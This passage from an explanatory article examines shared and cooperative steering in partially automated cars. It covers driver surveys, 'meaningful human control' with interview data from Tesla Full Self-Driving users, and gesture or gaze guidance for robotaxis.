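The survey also provides some support for shared control. When shown videos of driving situations, owners with cooperative systems were more likely to want to steer towards one side of the lane and, when a large vehicle was alongside, to want their hands on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues suggest that cooperative steering is fairly intuitive and may keep drivers engaged. It also lets drivers express a small, temporary wish, such as more room beside a lorry, without switching off the automation.

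These answers describe what owners would want to do, and their behaviour on the road may differ. People who choose a Ford may also differ from people who choose a Tesla in ways unrelated to steering. But the mistaken belief was common among owners of all four makes, so many people seem to expect that they can steer without the automation switching off.

### Control that is more than holding the wheel

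Philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" for what would make it fair to hold a supervising driver responsible. It has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, such as a driver's reason for changing lanes smoothly. Tracing requires that the outcome can be connected to at least one person in the loop of control. Tracking resembles following the user's intent, but it also covers other people's reasons, such as a cyclist's need for space.

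*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) looked for tracking in interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Software found passages in which drivers mentioned a task, such as braking, near a word about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. The table combines their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

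| How the driver felt | The car did what they expected | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car did what they expected. This is partly true by definition, because every driver expects the car to be safe. The researchers also used the same passages to judge whether the car did what the driver expected and whether the driver felt safe. The drivers volunteered through social media and may have been unusually keen on the technology.

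The 13 cases in which drivers felt safe although the car did something unexpected are more informative. Some relied on being able to take over, including one who kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others assumed that the car's choice was better than their own. One described the car moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be.

A driver who is ready to override the car still has real control over it, but starts to give up that control by assuming that the car's surprising choices are right, and may then not step in when a choice is wrong. A driver's feeling of safety is therefore poor evidence that the car is under meaningful human control.

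Blended steering makes tracing harder. If a car using HOCD crashes while the driver has a share of 0.2, the driver may have tried to avoid the crash but lacked enough control. A fair system would record both steering inputs and λ. It would also let the driver take over completely with one clear action, as Fridman's prototype does when the driver applies force to the wheel.

### When nobody in the car can drive

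A car without a steering wheel can't combine a passenger's steering with its own, and the passenger can't take over if the car fails without warning. People can still teach the system, because developers can train it with human interventions before it goes into service and passengers can rate their rides afterwards.

Passengers could also guide the car without driving it. Hybrid Eyes shows how someone might point out another vehicle with a glance and a tap. Several participants disliked tapping the steering wheel, and some preferred a button near their resting hand, which would work just as well in a car without a wheel. *A Novel Human-Machine Collaboration Approach for Autonomous Driving with Hand Gesture-based Guidance*, by Zhang, Hu and Lv, describes another method for highly automated cars. A camera tracks the driver's hand, and a display on the windscreen shows where the gesture points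 on the road. The car uses the gesture as a suggestion for its plan but remains responsible for avoiding collisions, obeying traffic rules and controlling its movement precisely.

The evidence that people supervise badly is a much weaker objection to robotaxis that accept passengers' suggestions than to Level 2 cars. A Level 2 car depends on its driver to notice what it has missed, so it is a serious problem if the driver doesn't take over in 15% of failures. A robotaxi that accepts suggestions has to drive safely whether or not it gets any. Its passenger can sleep if she likes, and needs to speak or point only when she wants something. If she points to the space behind the flower stall, the car can mark it on the windscreen before it commits to stopping there.
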